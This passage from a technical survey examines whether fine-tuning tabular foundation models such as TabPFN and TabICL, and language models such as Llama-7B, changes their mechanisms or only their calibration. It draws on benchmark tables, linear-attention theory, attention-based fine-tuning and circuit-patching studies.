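- full supervised fine-tuning, for up to ten epochs
- LoRA, applied to either kind of training

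The study measures calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), maximum calibration error (the largest gap in any confidence bin) and the Brier score, which also reflects refinement. The table shows how full supervised fine-tuning affects accuracy and ECE, both in percent.

| Model | TALENT accuracy | TALENT ECE | CC18 accuracy | CC18 ECE | TabZilla accuracy | TabZilla ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
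| TabPFN | 85.1 → 84.6 | 2.76 → 2.87 | 87.1 → 87.0 | 3.75 → 3.81 | 87.5 → 84.3 | 4.31 → 4.69 |
| TabDPT | 84.1 → 82.0 | 3.08 → 5.48 | 86.7 → 85.0 | 4.43 → 4.97 | 88.1 → 83.4 | 4.35 → 7.13 |
| OrionMSP | 84.6 → 79.1 | 2.19 → 4.71 | 87.2 → 80.0 | 3.19 → 5.50 | 88.2 → 74.5 | 3.10 → 7.73 |
| OrionBiX | 83.5 → 77.0 | 3.24 → 7.53 | 86.5 → 71.3 | 3.25 → 11.31 | 87.3 → 64.8 | 3.85 → 15.81 |
| TabICL | 84.7 → 76.7 | 2.19 → 7.68 | 86.7 → 68.4 | 3.71 → 11.56 | 87.3 → 56.7 | 3.69 → 15.34 |
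| Mitra | 39.2 → 54.6 | 22.38 → 17.23 | 36.1 → 54.1 | 21.38 → 15.39 | 31.5 → 46.1 | 19.46 → 20.23 |

After fine-tuning, accuracy and calibration both got worse on all three benchmarks for every model except Mitra, though TabPFN hardly changed on CC18. Mitra improved on both measures on TALENT and CC18. On TabZilla its accuracy rose, but its calibration error also rose slightly. Mitra's accuracy before fine-tuning was so far below that of the other models that something in the set-up probably failed, so its gains are weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects a working model.

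A single output temperature can't lower accuracy, so fine-tuning clearly changed more than confidence in OrionBiX and TabICL, which both lost accuracy. Their confidence also changed. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error, so TabICL's average confidence on TabZilla was at least 83.6% before fine-tuning and at most 72.1% after. It fell by more than 11 points, while accuracy fell by about 31.

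Losses this large probably come more from the training recipe than from fine-tuning in general. With the validation safeguard that Ning and colleagues used, fine-tuning improved the newer TabICL v2 on average.

Meta-learning had milder effects, and here the two measures sometimes separate.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, CC18 | 87.1 → 88.4 | 3.75 → 3.46 | 0.125 → 0.118 |
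| TabPFN, TabZilla | 87.5 → 86.6 | 4.31 → 3.88 | 0.128 → 0.134 |
| TabICL, CC18 | 86.7 → 86.6 | 3.71 → 4.26 | 0.127 → 0.135 |

On CC18, TabPFN improved on all three measures in the table, although its maximum calibration error rose slightly, from 28.8% to 29.9%. On TabZilla, TabPFN's calibration error fell, but its accuracy and Brier score got worse, so the tuned probabilities were worse overall. TabICL's result on CC18 is the closest to a pure change in confidence, since its accuracy barely changed. A fitted temperature might undo the damage to its calibration, but the study didn't try one on any model. Larger changes in accuracy on individual datasets could also cancel out in the averages over 63 datasets.

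Some of the calibration figures are doubtful. The values for LoRA match those for the corresponding full updates to four decimal places, even where accuracy differs by more than ten points, so they can't show how LoRA affects calibration. The frozen OrionBiX has a Brier score of 0.242 on TabZilla, almost twice that of other models with similar accuracy and calibration error, so its apparent improvement to 0.142 after meta-learning is hard to trust.

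### Fine-tuning on a chosen scoring rule

Researchers can fine-tune TabPFN's regression model on any proper loss for its binned predictions. One of these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with the actual outcome y at every threshold x:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx$$

The squared difference at each threshold x is the Brier score of a yes-or-no prediction that the outcome will be at most x. The continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS) uses log loss instead, so it penalises confident errors more heavily. Each threshold is a two-class problem, so a gain on either score can come from calibration, refinement or both, as in classification.

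Landsgesell and Knoll (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a variant of TabPFN-2.5 on 20 datasets with at most 3,000 rows each. They trained one version on CRLS and another on an energy score with β = 1.8. The energy score equals CRPS at β = 1 and squared error at β = 2. The table gives the average improvement over the frozen model, with the median in brackets.

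| Metric | Tuned on CRLS | Tuned on energy score |
|---|---|---|
| CRLS | 2.27% (1.47%) | not reported |
| CRPS | not reported | 2.76% (0.79%) |
| 95% interval score | 3.87% (1.76%) | 2.24% (0.94%) |
| RMSE | 1.67% (0.96%) | 2.16% (0.80%) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.65% (0.21%) | 4.28% (1.46%) |

Training on CRLS improved CRLS in 79 of 100 comparisons, which appear to be five cross-validation folds for each of the 20 datasets. The gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The energy-score run is less direct evidence that a model improves on the rule it trains on, because the reported metrics don't include the β = 1.8 score used in training. Landsgesell and Knoll also chose that run's checkpoint by mean absolute error, which may explain why that metric improved most. They found that changing the early-stopping metric strongly affected the results.

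A model with a different predictive distribution does not necessarily compute something different. Every strictly proper scoring rule leads to the true distribution given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but with limited data the rules weight errors differently and can lead to different models. An output correction can also adapt to a rule, since a user could choose the temperature that gives the lowest CRLS on validation data. The metrics in the table can't rule out such a correction, because a temperature can change the median and mean of a skewed distribution as well as its width.

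The improvement in RMSE is mild evidence of something more than a temperature change. Changing the temperature of a symmetric predicted distribution does not move its mean, so Landsgesell and Knoll could measure RMSE separately on test rows where the frozen model's distribution is nearly symmetric. A gain on those rows would have to come from better-centred predictions, although a constant shift of all predictions could also produce it.

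Frozen TabPFN does produce intervals with the wrong width, an error that output scaling could correct. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on engineering and mathematical functions in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*. They measured the interval score, which adds the width of a 95% interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. On a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, with 400 training rows and little noise, the score was 0.082, almost all of it from width. The typical prediction error was 0.013 on the same scale. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, intervals of the right width would score about 0.061. Narrowing the intervals could thus improve the score by about a quarter without making the predictions more accurate.

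The ten-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local minima, gave a different result with the same number of rows and the same noise level. Its score was 0.993, close to the 0.982 that normal errors of the observed size would give. A temperature that suits the wing formula would therefore make the intervals for Ackley too narrow, so a fair baseline needs a correction fitted to each table.

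For regression, that correction can act on percentiles. If 12% of held-out outcomes fall below the model's predicted 5th percentile, the correction relabels this point as the 12th percentile and adjusts the others in the same way. If the tuned model still has a better CRLS after both models are corrected, part of its gain comes from something other than fixing this type of calibration error.

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) repeated the comparison on 101 datasets. On CRPS, the version tuned on CRLS had an average rank of 11.1, compared with 18.2 for the frozen model. This improvement on a rule the model was not tuned on suggests that the gain is not specific to the training loss. However, correcting a distribution that is too wide or too narrow would also improve results on both rules. The effects were also small, as both versions differed from the best model by an amount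 that the benchmark classifies as negligible.

ScoringBench includes one correction that leaves the weights unchanged, a conformal wrapper that uses errors on held-out rows to adjust a model's predictive distribution. It did not improve TabICL v2's interval score or other proper scores. Landsgesell and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on a CRPS-type loss, which already rewards calibration. The wrapper may also have discarded useful detail about the shape of the distribution. The result therefore doesn't show that output corrections would fail on TabPFN-2.5, the model that Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned.

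### Corrections that leave the weights alone

TabPFN checkpoints already include the simplest correction, a softmax temperature, which is 0.9 in versions up to TabPFN-3 and 1.0 in TabPFN-3.5. A comparison of frozen and tuned models should use the same temperature for both, during training as well as prediction. If the training code computed the loss at 1.0 but the tuned model predicted at 0.9, the logits would be 11% larger at prediction than in the training loss. The measured effect of fine-tuning would then include this mismatch.

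A stored temperature is a compromise across many tables, while fine-tuning adapts to a single one, so the fairer baseline is to fit the frozen model's temperature on validation data from the same table. This usually requires no extra labels, because fine-tuning already sets rows aside to decide when to stop. If the frozen model then matches the fine-tuned model's log loss, there is no gain left for a new mechanism to explain. However, if the frozen model later receives the validation rows as additional context, the temperature fitted with the smaller context may no longer be right.

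Temperature can't correct a model that favours one class too much. This happens under label shift, when class frequencies differ between the context and the new cases but each class otherwise looks the same. If π(y) is the frequency of class y in the context and π′(y) its frequency among the new cases, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

$$p'(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

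Suppose 80% of a lender's past applicants repaid, but only half of the new ones will. A predicted repayment probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Correcting for the lower repayment rate divides these odds by 4, which reduces the probability to 0.43 and changes the decision. The model's computation stays the same. With two classes, the correction only shifts the output intercept, so it can raise accuracy but not ROC AUC.

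In practice, the new class frequencies are usually unknown. *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* (2026) presents DistPFN, which addresses TabPFN's tendency to favour the majority class of its context. DistPFN reduces the influence of the context's class frequencies and gives more weight to the model's predicted probabilities. A variant, DistPFN-T, uses a temperature to set the strength of the adjustment based on how far the predictions differ from the context frequencies. The paper reports that, on more than 250 OpenML datasets, several TabPFN-based models improved substantially under label shift and maintained their performance without it.

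A fine-tuned model can learn the same adjustment from its training rows. Its accuracy would rise, and it would still be more accurate than a frozen model with temperature scaling. A researcher might then attribute the gain to better attention when only the assumed class frequencies have changed. Comparing the tuned model with a frozen one that has both a fitted temperature and a class correction would reveal this mistake.

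None of the fine-tuning comparisons above includes such a baseline. The discrete-choice study, *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, and Landsgesell and Knoll all compare tuned models with uncorrected frozen ones. The conformal wrapper in ScoringBench was tested on a different model from the one Landsgesell and Knoll tuned. In the work on attention, the closest equivalents are Kim and colleagues' comparison with DistPFN and Ning and colleagues' head-only training of TabPFN-3, although training the head can change more than calibration.

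## Updating attention weights and value weights separately

The gains from training only the query and key matrices of TabPFN-3 and from training only its value and output matrices were too close to rank. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studies a model small enough to calculate the effect of each kind of update exactly. In that model, updating all the weights can destroy the ability to learn from examples, while updating only the value weights mostly preserves it. A value update partly rescales the output and partly changes it in a way that no rescaling could.

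### Linear attention on a regression task

Each task is a vector θ with d entries. An input x comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and its response is y = θᵀx + e, where e is noise with variance σ². The prompt contains n examples, each written as (1, x_i, y_i), followed by the query (1, x, 0), where the 0 replaces the unknown response.

Linear attention drops the softmax. The attention logits themselves serve as weights, so they can be negative and needn't add up to 1. The model has one layer, a value matrix V, and a matrix Q that merges the query and key matrices. If we leave out the entries that play no part in the results below, the prediction is

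$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^\top Q_{11}x+q)\,(v_{21}^\top x_i+v_{22}\,y_i)+(x^\top Q_{11}x+q)\,v_{21}^\top x\Big]$$

In each product inside the sum, the first bracket is the weight of example i and the second is its value. The last term is the query attending to itself, and it is the only term left when the prompt has no examples.

Lee and colleagues model pretraining as minimising the average error over random tasks, with m examples in each prompt. As m grows, the best solution approaches v₂₂ = 1 and Q₁₁ = Σ⁻¹, with v₂₁ and q at zero. The model then averages x_i y_i over the examples, which gives about Σθ, and multiplies by Σ⁻¹ to recover θ. Without examples, it predicts 0 for every input, which is the best guess when θ could point in any direction.

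Fine-tuning starts from this solution and uses data from a single target task, θ₀. It minimizes the zero-shot loss, which is the squared error on prompts without examples. In the tabular studies, by contrast, the tuned model always trains with labelled rows in its context.

### The effect of each update

When every attention parameter can change, the model can reach the lowest possible zero-shot error, σ². One way is to set Q₁₁ = 0, v₂₁ = wθ₀ and q = 1/w for any positive w, which makes the self-attention term equal θ₀ᵀx. This removes Q₁₁, the part of the model that compares the query with the examples. No exact solution can keep the pretrained Q₁₁, because the zero-shot prediction, (v₂₁ᵀx)(xᵀQ₁₁x + q), can equal θ₀ᵀx for every x only if xᵀQ₁₁x is always zero. With the pretrained value, Σ⁻¹, xᵀQ₁₁x is positive for every nonzero x.

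Adding examples to the prompt now makes the prediction worse. Every example gets the same weight, 1/w, whatever the query is, and the values average to zero because the inputs and responses do. The useful self-attention term also shrinks by a factor of n + 1. With many examples, the prediction tends to 0 on every task, including θ₀.

If Q keeps its pretrained value and only V can change, the zero-shot prediction is v₂₁ᵀx times xᵀΣ⁻¹x. The best choice is v₂₁ = θ₀/(d + 4), which gives the right answer multiplied by xᵀΣ⁻¹x/(d + 4). Because that factor varies from input to input, the prediction has an error of 2/(d + 4) times θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ in addition to the noise. In high dimensions the factor varies little and the extra error is small.

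The zero-shot loss doesn't determine v₂₂, because v₂₂ multiplies responses and a prompt without examples has none. Lee and colleagues again call the free value w, and choose the w closest to the pretrained value, which is near 1 when m is large compared with d. The tuned model can therefore still learn from examples, but its predictions lean slightly towards the target task.

Adding a few-shot loss, which measures the error on prompts that contain examples from θ₀, determines w. With many examples, the best value of w is (d + 3)/(d + 4). The examples then contribute that fraction of the answer and v₂₁ contributes the remaining 1/(d + 4), so the total is exactly right on θ₀. On a different task, the two contributions no longer add up to the correct answer.

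For example, with one input of variance 1, no noise, and a target task of slope 2, a value-only update sets v₂₁ to 2/5 = 0.4.

| What fine-tuning updates | Prediction without examples | Many examples, true slope 2 | Many examples, true slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2x | −2x |
| All attention parameters | 2x | 0 | 0 |
| Values, w = 1 | 0.4x³ | 2.4x | −1.6x |
| Values with few-shot loss, w = 0.8 | 0.4x³ | 2x | −1.2x |

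Fine-tuning with the few-shot loss removes the error on the target task but doubles the error in the slope on the opposite task, from 0.4 to 0.8.

### How much of a value update is output scaling

Changing v₂₂ alone only scales the output. Since v₂₁ is zero in the pretrained model, setting v₂₂ to 0.8 multiplies every prediction by 0.8, whatever the prompt contains. A user could get the same result by multiplying the model's output by 0.8.

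The zero-shot gain can't come from scaling, because the pretrained prediction is 0 and any multiple of it is still 0. The whole gain comes from v₂₁, which stores the target task in the weights. With many examples in the prompt, the tuned prediction tends to

$$\hat y\to w\,\theta^\top x+\frac{1}{d+4}\,\theta_0^\top x$$

For one task in one dimension, this still looks like scaling, but the factor depends on the task. At w = 1, the tuned model multiplies the old prediction by 1.2 when the true slope is 2 and by 0.8 when it is −2, and it reverses the prediction's sign when the slope is −0.2.

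With two inputs, the comparison fails even within one task. Suppose the examples come from θ = (1, 0) and the target task is θ₀ = (0, 1). The pretrained model predicts x₁, while the value-tuned model with w = 1 predicts x₁ + x₂/6. Two queries with the same x₁ but different x₂ used to get the same prediction and now get different ones. No function of the old prediction can produce this difference, so by the recalibration test this is a change in refinement. Yet fine-tuning has not changed the attention weights. A value update can therefore change the predictions without changing how much attention each example gets, and studies of attention maps would miss this.

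### Experiments and what the model leaves out

Lee and colleagues trained the linear model on tasks with five inputs, noise variance 0.1 and a target vector of length 1, using 20 examples in pretraining. The measured errors matched the theory. At these settings, the formulas give the following errors, where 0.10 is the minimum.

| What fine-tuning updates | No examples, task θ₀ | 20 examples, task θ₀ | 20 examples, task −θ₀ |
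|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All attention parameters | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Values | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Values with few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

After a full update, the model given 20 examples has a higher error than one that always predicts 0, whose error is 1.10. Versions with two attention heads and with separate query and key matrices behaved similarly. When training with both losses, Lee and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the few-shot loss to zero, because near the zero-shot optimum a further step on the few-shot loss raises the zero-shot error.

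They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy with no examples in the prompt but lowered it with seven. Updating only the value matrices raised zero-shot accuracy by a similar amount and preserved seven-shot accuracy. Adding the few-shot loss improved seven-shot accuracy on humanities questions but lowered it on science and engineering questions. These changes are all in the direction the theory predicts. However, the experiment used only one small model, which may already have been instruction-tuned, and Lee and colleagues describe the results as illustrative.

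The theory explains less about larger models because it leaves out the softmax. In linear attention, doubling Q₁₁ in the pretrained model doubles every prediction, so changing the attention temperature has the same effect as scaling the output. With a softmax, the two changes can move a prediction in opposite directions. The linear model therefore can't represent sharper attention, the simplest explanation for several of the tabular results.

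The softmax also affects the theorem about full updates. In a one-layer softmax model, a query alone in its prompt gives itself an attention weight of 1 whatever Q is. The zero-shot loss would then not depend on Q, and training the values alone could reach the minimum error. Real prompts contain many tokens even without solved examples, so training does change the queries and keys of a language model. But the theorem's mechanism, in which full fine-tuning destroys in-context learning by driving Q₁₁ to zero, depends on linear attention.

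The theory also leaves out feed-forward layers and the indirect effect of value updates on attention in later layers. Even the pretrained model is a weak learner. On noiseless tasks with d inputs, it does worse with 1 to d − 2 examples than with none, because it averages x_i y_i instead of solving for the best-fitting line.

### Training on the attention scores

In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and change only the queries and keys of language models. Their method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), computes the training loss from the attention scores instead of the model's answer. It targets induction heads, which they define as heads whose attention from the last token of the prompt falls mainly on the example labels. Earlier work had found that predictions lean towards whichever label these heads attend to.

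For each head, ABFT adds up the attention that the last token gives to the k label tokens. It treats the head as an induction head only if the sum exceeds k/(k + log n_t), where n_t is the length of the prompt in tokens. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46 if the logarithm is natural. Other heads contribute no loss. For an induction head, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=A\sum_{i\in I^-}\alpha_i+B\sum_{i\in I^+}(1-\alpha_i)$$

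where α_i is the attention on label token i, I⁺ contains the labels that match the query's true label, and I⁻ contains the others. Suppose a prompt has one positive and one negative review, and the query is positive. With the starting values A = 0.5 and B = 1, attention of 0.3 on "positive" and 0.4 on "negative" gives a loss of 0.9. Shifting it to 0.6 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.45. During training, a controller adjusts A to keep the number of induction heads stable, because the penalty tends to reduce it and the reward to increase it.

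Cho and colleagues tested nine models on eight classification datasets, with tasks including sentiment, question type, emotion and hate speech. For each dataset, they trained on 512 prompts that each contained four examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Frozen | Frozen, recalibrated | ABFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50.1 | 48.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
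| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.3 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| s1.1 32B | 78.8 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

The gains vary greatly between tasks. Llama 3 8B improved from 62.3% to 92.7% at telling subjective from objective sentences, but fell from 92.9% to 92.5% on film reviews. The consistency of its predictions across different selections of prompt examples also rose, from 77% to 92%.

The recalibrated column is an output-level control, which most of the tabular studies lack. It uses contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for some labels, and this lowered average accuracy on all nine models. That is evidence against label bias as the source of ABFT's gain, but it isn't decisive, because contextual calibration doesn't choose its correction to maximise accuracy. A model that scores 62.3% on a two-class task may rank the sentences well but have its decision threshold in the wrong place. Fitting an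 intercept to the same 512 labelled prompts would show how much of the rise to 92.7% a better threshold could produce.

Changing only the queries and keys produced these gains, but the models may not have become better at finding relevant examples. To attend to "positive" labels for a positive review, a head needs a query vector that already carries information about the review's sentiment. Training also updates the queries and keys in earlier layers, so those layers may have learned to classify the review, while the later heads only pass on the result.

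One experiment suggests that something besides copying labels improved. When the true label didn't appear among the examples, the tuned model's induction heads were almost inactive, but the model was still more accurate than with no examples. Cho and colleagues attribute this to an unknown mechanism.

Pushing attention towards the right labels in every head also works less well. Llama 3 8B reached 80.2% with the filter for induction heads and 70.4% without it. When the filter was kept, the model reached 63.5% without the penalty for wrong labels and 58.8% without the reward for right ones. Both results are below the frozen model's.

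Cho and colleagues compared ABFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's answers, using four models compressed to 4-bit weights. Accuracy is again in percent, and "other tasks" means datasets that the model was not trained on.

| Model | Frozen | ABFT, same task | Ordinary, same task | ABFT, other tasks | Ordinary, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
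| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 72.6 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 56B | 71.0 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 64.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.2 to 2.7 times as long as ABFT and needed gradients for 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 33 million for ABFT. It was more accurate on the trained task, though by only 0.05 points on the 14B model, and it reduced performance more on other tasks.

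Cho and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary fine-tuning on prompts with examples implicitly includes the ABFT objective. Using GPT-2 XL and one sentiment dataset, they mixed the weight changes from the two methods in different proportions and found that accuracy did not collapse anywhere between the two tuned models. Ordinary fine-tuning had also shifted the model's attention maps towards the correct labels.

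Neither finding shows that the two methods work the same way. Both runs start from the same pretrained weights, and modest updates from a shared starting point can often be combined without losing accuracy. As with TabPFN v2, the shift in attention may result from better predictions rather than cause them. A more direct test would be to reset the ordinarily tuned model's query and key matrices to their pretrained values.

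### A shift in which task the model infers

Fine-tuning could cause the losses on other tasks in the last table by destroying abilities or by only stopping the model from using them. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue for the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They propose that a model first infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data while leaving the abilities needed for other tasks largely intact.

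Their main experiment also uses linear regression from examples, but with a full transformer. They pretrained it on a mixture of two kinds of task. In one, the weight vector came from a fixed list, which the model could memorise. In the other, it came from a normal distribution, so the model had to estimate it from the prompt. The ideal prediction for such a mixture uses the weight vector

$$\hat\theta=g\,\hat\theta_{\text{list}}+(1-g)\,\hat\theta_{\text{normal}}$$

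where g is the probability, given the examples, that the task came from the list. The other two terms are the best estimates under each assumption. Kotha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on tasks from the list alone. It improved on those and got worse on the others, as if g had become too high.

As an invented example, suppose the slope estimated from a prompt's examples is 1.5, the nearest slope on the list is 2, and the evidence favours the normal distribution by 4 to 1. With equal prior odds, g is 0.2 and the model predicts a slope of 1.6. If fine-tuning raises the prior odds of the list to 20 to 1, g rises to 0.83 and the predicted slope to 1.92, although both estimates are unchanged.

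To test whether the old ability had survived, Kotha and colleagues changed the prompt so that it looked less like the fine-tuning data but required the same skill. In the regression experiment, they multiplied all the responses in the prompt by a constant and divided the model's prediction by the same constant. With a factor of 4, the slope in the example becomes 6. This is so far from anything on the list that the model should go back to estimating the slope. If it predicts about 6x, dividing by 4 gives 1.5x. The scaling recovered part of the lost performance without changing the weights, so fine-tuning could not have erased all the ability.

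For language models, they translated prompts into other languages, since most fine-tuning data is in English. This recovered some of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had suppressed. But translation changes more than the apparent task, so the result is harder to interpret than that of the regression experiment. The test also detects only abilities that a changed prompt can bring out, so failing to recover an ability wouldn't prove that it was gone.

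Under the formulas that Lee and colleagues published later, this recovery would work in one case and fail in another. In the one-dimensional example, the value-tuned model with w = 1 predicts −1.6x when the true slope is −2. Multiplying the responses by 4 raises the slope in the prompt to −8, and the prediction becomes −7.6x, because the stored 0.4 doesn't grow with the responses. Dividing this prediction by 4 gives −1.9x, which recovers most of the lost accuracy. The fully tuned model gives every example the same weight regardless of the query, so larger responses only change a constant added to every prediction, and no factor brings the slope back. Whether fine-tuning suppresses in-context learning or erases it may therefore depend on which weights change and how close training comes to its optimum.

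*Deeper Insights Without Updates* reports a result that could also reflect suppression. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on Boolean expressions scored 66.3% on similar expressions but 0.1% on expressions from a different distribution. If the questions have two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably stopped giving valid answers. However, the frozen model with examples in its prompt scored 24.7% on the new expressions, which is also below chance, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

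The effect of a shift in the inferred task depends on the prompt and the query, so it isn't output scaling. Two prompts can lead to the same pretrained prediction while giving different evidence about the task, and a change in the prior odds will then move their predictions by different amounts. An output intercept therefore can't correct the shift, although it can correct a change in class frequencies. Under the recalibration test, much of the effect would count as refinement, and accuracy and ranking could both change.

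In the regression example, the model computes both estimates as before and only combines them differently, so this isn't a new mechanism in the usual sense either. In the Bayesian formula for in-context learning, fine-tuning changes the prior probability of each task but not the prediction that the task implies. Attention may well change along with the prior, and we couldn't use an attention map to distinguish this from a newly learned way of comparing rows. Recovering the old behaviour by changing the prompt is better evidence that the old computation remains, since a model that had lost it couldn't return to it.

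If fine-tuning a tabular model shifts its prior, the gain should shrink as the context grows, because each labelled row adds evidence about the task. Researchers could test this by giving the same tuned model and its frozen counterpart more rows of the same table. If the gain shrinks, a better prior is a plausible cause. Better calibration could produce the same pattern if the frozen model also becomes better calibrated with more rows, so researchers would need to recalibrate both models at each context size.

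## Language-model circuits before and after fine-tuning

Kotha and colleagues inferred from a model's answers that an old ability had survived fine-tuning. Researchers can also look for the old computation inside the model by tracing a circuit before fine-tuning and testing it afterwards. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The best-known study of this kind found that the fine-tuned model used nearly the same circuit, which performed the task more accurately than before. Researchers later reported larger changes on tasks that the pretrained model mostly gets wrong, but part of the disagreement comes from how each team defines a circuit.

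### Finding the object in the box

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B short descriptions of seven boxes, each labelled with a random letter and containing one object. A prompt might start with "The key is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "key". The answer appears only in the prompt, so the model has to find it there, much as an in-context learner has to find the relevant example. The descriptions name the object before the box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't succeed by finding a matching string and copying the word after it.

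"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all weights trainable. Neither arithmetic model was fine-tuned on the box task, in which a model must name the object in a given box, yet both reached an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for Llama-7B.

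Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the signal one component sends to another. They took the replacement signal from a prompt with different boxes and objects, and considered a path important if the probability of the right word fell sharply. They started with the attention heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that feed those. After they removed heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 heads in four groups remained.

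| Group | Heads | Where the heads act | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | the box's letter in the description | collect information about that part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | the box's letter in the question | work out the position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | the last word | bring that position to the end of the prompt |
| Value fetchers | 40 | the last word | attend to the object at that position and copy it |

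A further patching experiment supports the roles assigned to the position detectors and position transmitters. Suppose the question in one prompt is about the third box and the question in another is about the first. If a group carries the box's position, copying its activations from the first prompt into the second should make the model name the third object of the second prompt. Both groups had this effect. The model apparently finds the answer by position, as "the third object", rather than simply carrying the letter F through to the end. The only evidence for the structure readers' role is where they attend.

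Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads active in each tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Full model | Circuit from Llama-7B | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

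Random sets of the same size had almost zero accuracy, well below the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven objects. The old circuit still works after fine-tuning, but its faithfulness of 0.89 understates the change, because most of Goat's accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Goat's full model gained 0.16 over Llama, while the 72 heads alone gained 0.07, so more than half of the improvement disappears when the other heads are switched off. With 500 prompts per model, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so this share is approximate.

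### Patching between models

Ordinary activation patching copies activations between two prompts in one model. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied them between two models that received the same prompt:

1. Run Goat on the prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama on the same prompt.
3. When Llama reaches those heads, replace their outputs with the stored ones.
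4. Let the rest of Llama finish the computation, and score its answer.

If copying a group's outputs from Goat into Llama raises Llama's accuracy, Goat's version of that group supplies something Llama's version lacks. The copying can work only if both models represent the information in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could have changed. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to the tuned model's accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' outputs helped considerably, though less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the tuned models pass on better information about position and fetch a better representation of the object.

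The result for the value fetchers doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the value fetchers themselves. Suppose the only change in Goat is a clearer position signal. Its value fetchers would then attend to the right object more often, and their stored output would already contain the word "key". Copying that output into Llama would correct Llama's answer even if the value fetchers had the same weights in both models, because a late group's output reflects every earlier improvement. The result for the transmitters is more informative because it shows that at least part of the gain arises at or before that step.

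Copying a head's output also doesn't show why the output improved. The head could be attending to a different object, attending more sharply to the same one, or carrying a better value from it. The studies of TabPFN had to distinguish these possibilities, and doing so here would require exchanging attention weights and values one at a time.

### The same steps, more accurately

The results of the box experiments fall between the two main explanations. The tuned models still detect a position, transmit it and fetch an object, but they get the answer right more often. Output scaling can't produce this gain in accuracy, and there is little reason to attribute it to a new mechanism, because the steps and many of the components are the same.

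The retrieval account of TabPFN v2 would fit the same description, since in that account fine-tuning keeps the comparison of rows and only makes it more accurate. This would count as refinement under the recalibration test, but an explanation of the frozen model would remain partly valid. It would still describe the kind of computation correctly, though it wouldn't explain why a particular prompt or loan applicant now gets a different answer, which is often what a user wants to know.

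### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers studying a large language model have to infer its original mechanism before they can ask whether fine-tuning changed it. Jain and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by using models whose abilities they had specified themselves. They built some with Tracr, a library that compiles a program into transformer weights, so the computation is known exactly. They trained others on strings from a formal grammar and on simple tasks such as counting occurrences of a letter.

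In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that had learned mostly to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count the letter b, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting a as before and adding one. This shortcut, one of the wrappers they describe, gives five instead of two on a new string with four a's and two b's.

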